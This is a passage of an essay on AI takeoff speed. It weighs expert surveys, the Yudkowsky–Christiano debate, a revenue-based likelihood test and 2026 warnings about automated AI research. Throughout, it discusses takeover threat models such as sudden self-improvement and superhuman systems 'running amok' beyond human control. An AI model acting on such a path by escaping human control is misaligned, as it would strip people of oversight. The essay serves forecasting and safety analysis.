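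The typical machine-learning researcher seems to have expected a gentler aftermath to human-level AI than either man. In 2016 the middle half of answers ran from 1 to 25 percent for vastly superhuman AI within two years, and from 5 to 50 percent for dramatically faster progress. Similarly, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, who expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI in less than 30 years. That survey set a lower bar for human-level AI, requiring only that machines do most human professions as well as a typical person. These answers show no sign of a consensus for a sudden jump that the scaling laws could have overturned.

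Inconsistencies in the survey answers make them hard to interpret. In 2016, respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. But the median estimates for automating the job of AI researcher were between 80 and 124 years, depending on the region where respondents had studied. Taken literally, these forecasts mean that machines would be better than people at AI research decades before they could replace AI researchers. This is a serious problem for a survey about takeoff, since recursive self-improvement depends on automating that job. Sarma and colleagues point to a similar gap in 2023, when the forecast for automating all labor came 69 years after the forecast for HLMI, and warn that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Repeating a question in the same words removes some of these problems from comparisons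 between years, but it remains unclear what respondents thought they were answering.

Christiano's essay and OpenAI's scaling laws also both appeared between the first and second survey waves, so either could have caused a change between 2016 and 2022. Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2019, but they reworded many questions, and AI Impacts warns that much of their data is not directly comparable. In 2022 AI Impacts also asked earlier participants the same questions again to compare their answers over time. That design can distinguish people changing their minds from a change in who was surveyed, but the medians above are for whole samples. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a fourth wave in 2024.

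### What safety researchers told interviewers

No survey seems to have tracked AI safety researchers' views on takeoff between 2016 and 2020, the years that matter most. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published a survey of AI safety and governance researchers in 2021, but it was about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. One of its scenarios resembled Bostrom's, in which a single AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Answers about that scenario depend on views about both the speed of takeoff and whether one system gets far ahead, and a single survey cannot show whether either view changed.

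*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the safety research organization FAR AI, covers 17 interviews with safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, at least three years after the scaling laws. Four of the experts thought a "hard takeoff" likely and one thought it unlikely. The other twelve did not necessarily disagree with the four, because not every topic came up in every interview. The interviewer chose people partly for diversity of opinion, so the proportions are weak evidence of what the field as a whole believed. However, nobody from MIRI, the organization best known for expecting a hard takeoff, was available, so the four who thought it likely all came from elsewhere.

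The four did not all mean the same thing. The interviewer used "hard takeoff" for a leap to superintelligence within months, days or hours once AI can do AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who stressed the importance of that threshold, expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years, which is close to what Christiano calls slow. David Krueger thought it highly plausible that the world would go in less than a month from being disrupted but not revolutionized by very smart AI to having "superhuman AI systems running amok". That would probably be a fast takeoff on Christiano's test. Besides self-improvement, Krueger thought the cause might be governments abandoning safeguards under geopolitical pressure, or AI systems suddenly gaining access to more computing power, data or robots.

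The experts also disagreed about whether scaling would be enough. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be much like GPT-4 with improvements, though two of them mainly thought this was the case worth preparing for. Four expected something quite different. One of them, Daniel Filan, recalled that not long before, many people had expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, because it was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. He suspected people were now making the same mistake with language models. If he is right, the smooth scaling curves describe a different technology from the one that will take off.

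### Yudkowsky and Christiano on GPT-3

In his September 2021 debate with Christiano, sixteen months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Yudkowsky said the model had "a weirdly shallow kind of generality". He thought it was less intelligent than a chimpanzee but better than one at a wide variety of problems that could be posed as text. He attributed this to gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to reduce error. It can memorize shallow patterns far faster than evolution can write information into genes, so an AI can cover many subjects before it understands any of them deeply.

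Yudkowsky conceded that very large networks of GPT-3's type had followed a somewhat more gradual path than evolution had. He thought the same might not hold for systems like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games without being given their rules. His argument from human evolution still convinced him that a deeper kind of general intelligence was possible, and he thought developers might well find it before shallow systems got past regulators and into the wider economy. His expectation of a jump therefore rested on a different kind of AI from the one the new evidence covered.

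He also predicted that, whatever happened, someone would later be able to call GPT-3 a forerunner. But he said it was not transforming society because it had not crossed the threshold for doing so. His example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The first version was a forerunner of the second, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other methods. His argument is a fair warning against identifying forerunners in hindsight. It also makes his view difficult to test, because a weak system that improves smoothly can always count as another forerunner below the threshold.

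Christiano thought GPT-3 and its successors fitted his view that abilities first appear in a weak form, but he did not become very confident of a slow takeoff. In the online discussion where he accepted that early economic growth contained precedents for a fast takeoff, he put the chance of one, as he defined it, at about 30 percent. He gave 10 to 20 percent to "the kind of crazier world Eliezer imagines". When the other participant objected that his predictions were too confident, Christiano answered that he gave similar odds to several other strange futures, including one with no singularity, and could not see how to spread his probabilities more widely.

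His estimate of 30 percent does not show which way his view had moved. If he had already adjusted it for the scaling results by the illustrative ratio of 1.14, it would have been about 33 percent without them. That difference is too small to detect in an estimate this rough, which he introduced with "I'm at like".

### GPT-3 as evidence for a faster takeoff

The believer in fast takeoff who regretted not answering the 2018 essays, apparently Kokotajlo, drew the opposite lesson from the same models. GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 had come out about a year apart, and each was much better than the last. He argued that if AI improved that quickly as it entered the human range, it would cross the range quickly too.

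Progress can be fast even if the scaling law is smooth, because a company can move along the curve quickly, as OpenAI did. GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT-1, which OpenAI had released only two years earlier. By Kaplan's formula for model size, an increase of that size lowers the loss by about 43 percent. The weakness in this argument is that much of the pace came from building larger models, which cost more, so whether it would continue depended on how much companies were willing to spend.

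He thought most of Christiano and Grace's arguments addressed the wrong question, which was whether progress would be continuous. He wanted to know how long AI would take to go from "meh" to "dangerous", and when people would lose the ability to change course. He doubted that either had much to do with the growth of world output.

His second argument did not use GPT-3 directly. A slow takeoff needs years of visible economic change before the most powerful AI arrives, and he had independent reasons to expect such AI fairly soon, which left little time for that change. He thought Christiano reasoned the other way, expecting a slow takeoff, seeing no sign that it had begun, and concluding that AGI must be far off. Both arguments are valid, and someone who becomes more convinced that scaling will produce AGI soon has to either stop expecting a slow takeoff or accept that the economic change has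 already visibly begun. Garfinkel had described much the same reasoning before GPT-3 existed. GPT-3 made it more plausible that AGI was near, so for some readers the scaling evidence was a reason to expect a faster takeoff.

### Revenue as a test

By 2023 gradualists had begun to argue from revenue instead of loss curves. In an online exchange that year, apparently between Christiano and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, Christiano proposed judging the two views by the revenue of large, general deep learning systems. Slow takeoff implies that this revenue will reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, while fast takeoff implies some lower, unspecified figure.

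Christiano supposed that a believer in fast takeoff spreads probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over stopping points from $10 million to $10 trillion. That range contains six factors of ten. He guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023, which is two factors of ten up from the bottom and so rules out a third of the stopping points. If f is the fraction ruled out, the likelihood ratio in favor of slow takeoff is

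ratio = 1 / (1 − f)

which is 1.5 at $1 billion. The last column below applies the ratio to a person who starts with Christiano's 30 percent chance of a fast takeoff and has not yet taken any revenue into account.

| Annual revenue | Fraction ruled out | Likelihood ratio | Chance of fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 1.5 | 22% |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 | 18% |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 | 12.5% |
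| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 | 7% |

Byrnes, who thought a fast takeoff probable, rejected the premise that language models were early versions of AGI, so his view of takeoff made no prediction about their revenue. He compared it to the conservation of energy, which does not predict the half-life of tritium and loses no credibility when someone measures it. He also said that Christiano had invented the even spread of probability over the revenue levels at which AI short of AGI might stall. Hardly anyone would have predicted a stall below $1 billion, he argued, because translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry and computers had been doing the cheap end of it since the 1990s.

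Christiano replied that any belief about takeoff speed implies something about the impact of AI short of AGI, because if such AI transforms the world first, takeoff has been slow, whatever AGI does later. He concluded that Byrnes must expect such AI to have a smaller impact than that, and asked where its impact would stop and why. Byrnes suggested that it might level off at about the importance of the internet or the car. Christiano asked what principle would make an impact of $1 trillion possible but not one of $10 trillion.

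Christiano is right that fast takeoff implies some prediction here, and Byrnes is right that the first few factors of ten hardly test it. A person who puts all the stopping points between $1 trillion and $10 trillion has no reason to change their mind until revenue passes $1 trillion, so for them the first three rows of the table should all have a ratio of 1. As Christiano acknowledged, rising revenue before takeoff begins can count against a fast takeoff, but no ordinary year can count in favor of one.

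In the same exchange, Christiano said recent progress had doubled his probability that scaling up deep learning would soon lead to a transformation, from 25 percent to 50. That is a large change, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 3, but it concerns whether and how soon deep learning will work, and he had come to expect a gradual takeoff much earlier.

### The dispute over investment

Byrnes returned to the subject in 2025 and defended sudden takeoff. He estimated that more than 95 percent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance saw language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He wrote that most of them considered the old scenario of a sudden explosion somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". This is his impression of people he disagrees with, but if it is even roughly accurate, many researchers no longer thought they had to argue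 for the gradual view, which Christiano had to defend in 2018.

One reply, apparently from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, was more careful. He thought there was evidence against the sudden scenario, though nothing had falsified it. That scenario makes almost no prediction about investment before AGI, and Yudkowsky had expected little economic effect. The gradual view predicts massive investment, which had happened. Greenblatt put the likelihood ratio at about 2 to 1 in favor of the gradual view. That lowers a 50 percent probability of a sudden takeoff to 33 percent, but a 90 percent probability only to 82 percent.

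Even 2 to 1 may be too high. Investors' spending shows that they expect a transformation, not that one has begun. Yudkowsky had also described a company that spends heavily on scaling after an exciting result, and such a result could come years before AGI. Investment is better evidence against the specific scenario of a small, obscure, unfunded project. Greenblatt gave about a 3 percent chance to the extreme version, in which a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 advanced AI chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks.

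He was less dismissive of jumps in general. He thought there was about a 10 percent chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress before AI could fully automate AI research, and about a 20 percent chance of one before vastly superhuman AI. He thought people in AI safety somewhat underrated this possibility. A jump of that size might still fall well short of AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

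Greenblatt also listed his reasons for expecting a slower takeoff, only some of which were new. He cited observations of language models and other machine-learning systems. He thought AI would first reach each milestone by using a great deal of computing power, partly because of language models and partly because of older general considerations. Finally, he argued that people usually get a bad version of a technology before a good one, as Christiano had in 2018. He added that his view did not depend strongly on language models scaling all the way to AGI.

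### Whether takeoff has started

According to 80,000 Hours, many people grew skeptical in 2025 that AGI was close, and then in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warned of "a real risk" that progress will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. One signatory referred in a comment to "the coming intelligence explosion".

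Other forecasters expected less. Sarma and colleagues report that the median member of a panel of AI experts thought AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That would be an enormous effect by ordinary standards, but it does not imply that output doubles in a year. METR (2025), which measures AI abilities, found enough disagreement about the effects of automating AI research to run a pilot survey of 8 forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records.

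About eight years after Christiano's essay, a participant in another online discussion asked what anyone had learned about takeoff speeds from the evidence since then. Christiano's test concerns world output, which had not doubled in four years and showed no discernible effect from AI. The old debate was mostly about what happens when AI is much more advanced than anything yet built. On this account, takeoff had not started, so people had had little chance to observe whether it would be slow.

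Someone replied that takeoff had begun, but under conditions nobody had modeled. People used to treat takeoff as the time between AGI and superintelligence. Instead, AI had become better than most people in some areas while remaining worse in others, and was already making programmers and mathematicians more productive. This reply describes AI's abilities well, but it replaces Christiano's test with a different one. AI progress can be smooth and useful without yet producing the economic transformation that he said would come first.

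The first participant argued that the world of 2026 was not yet the one Christiano had predicted, where "crazy stuff is already happening" before incredibly powerful AI arrives. Anyone who thinks takeoff has begun, or expects it within a few years, is therefore describing something closer to what Christiano called fast takeoff. The participant did not think takeoff had begun or expect it within a few years.

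Suppose the first one-year doubling of world output begins at the start of 2029. Takeoff counts as slow in Christiano's sense only if output has already doubled over some four-year period, and the latest possible period runs from the end of 2024 to the end of 2028. If output grows by about 3 percent a year in 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37 percent a year in 2027 and 2028 to double in time. A researcher who expects a one-year doubling that soon and also expects a slow takeoff has to expect growth that fast to start almost at once.

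World output might also respond late to AI progress, even if that progress is gradual. In the 2025 discussion of Byrnes's essay, a commenter quoted an argument about the cost of checking an AI's work. Suppose a person charges $100 to do a job and $40 to check it, and an AI attempts the job for almost nothing. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, each job costs an average of $50, because someone has to check every attempt and redo one in ten. At 99 percent, the average is $41. Once the AI is reliable enough for customers to stop checking, the cost falls to nearly zero. The AI has improved smoothly, but most of the demand for human labor disappears in the last step. If many jobs are like this, world output could stay close to its old trend and then depart from it suddenly, and Christiano's test would classify the takeoff as fast.
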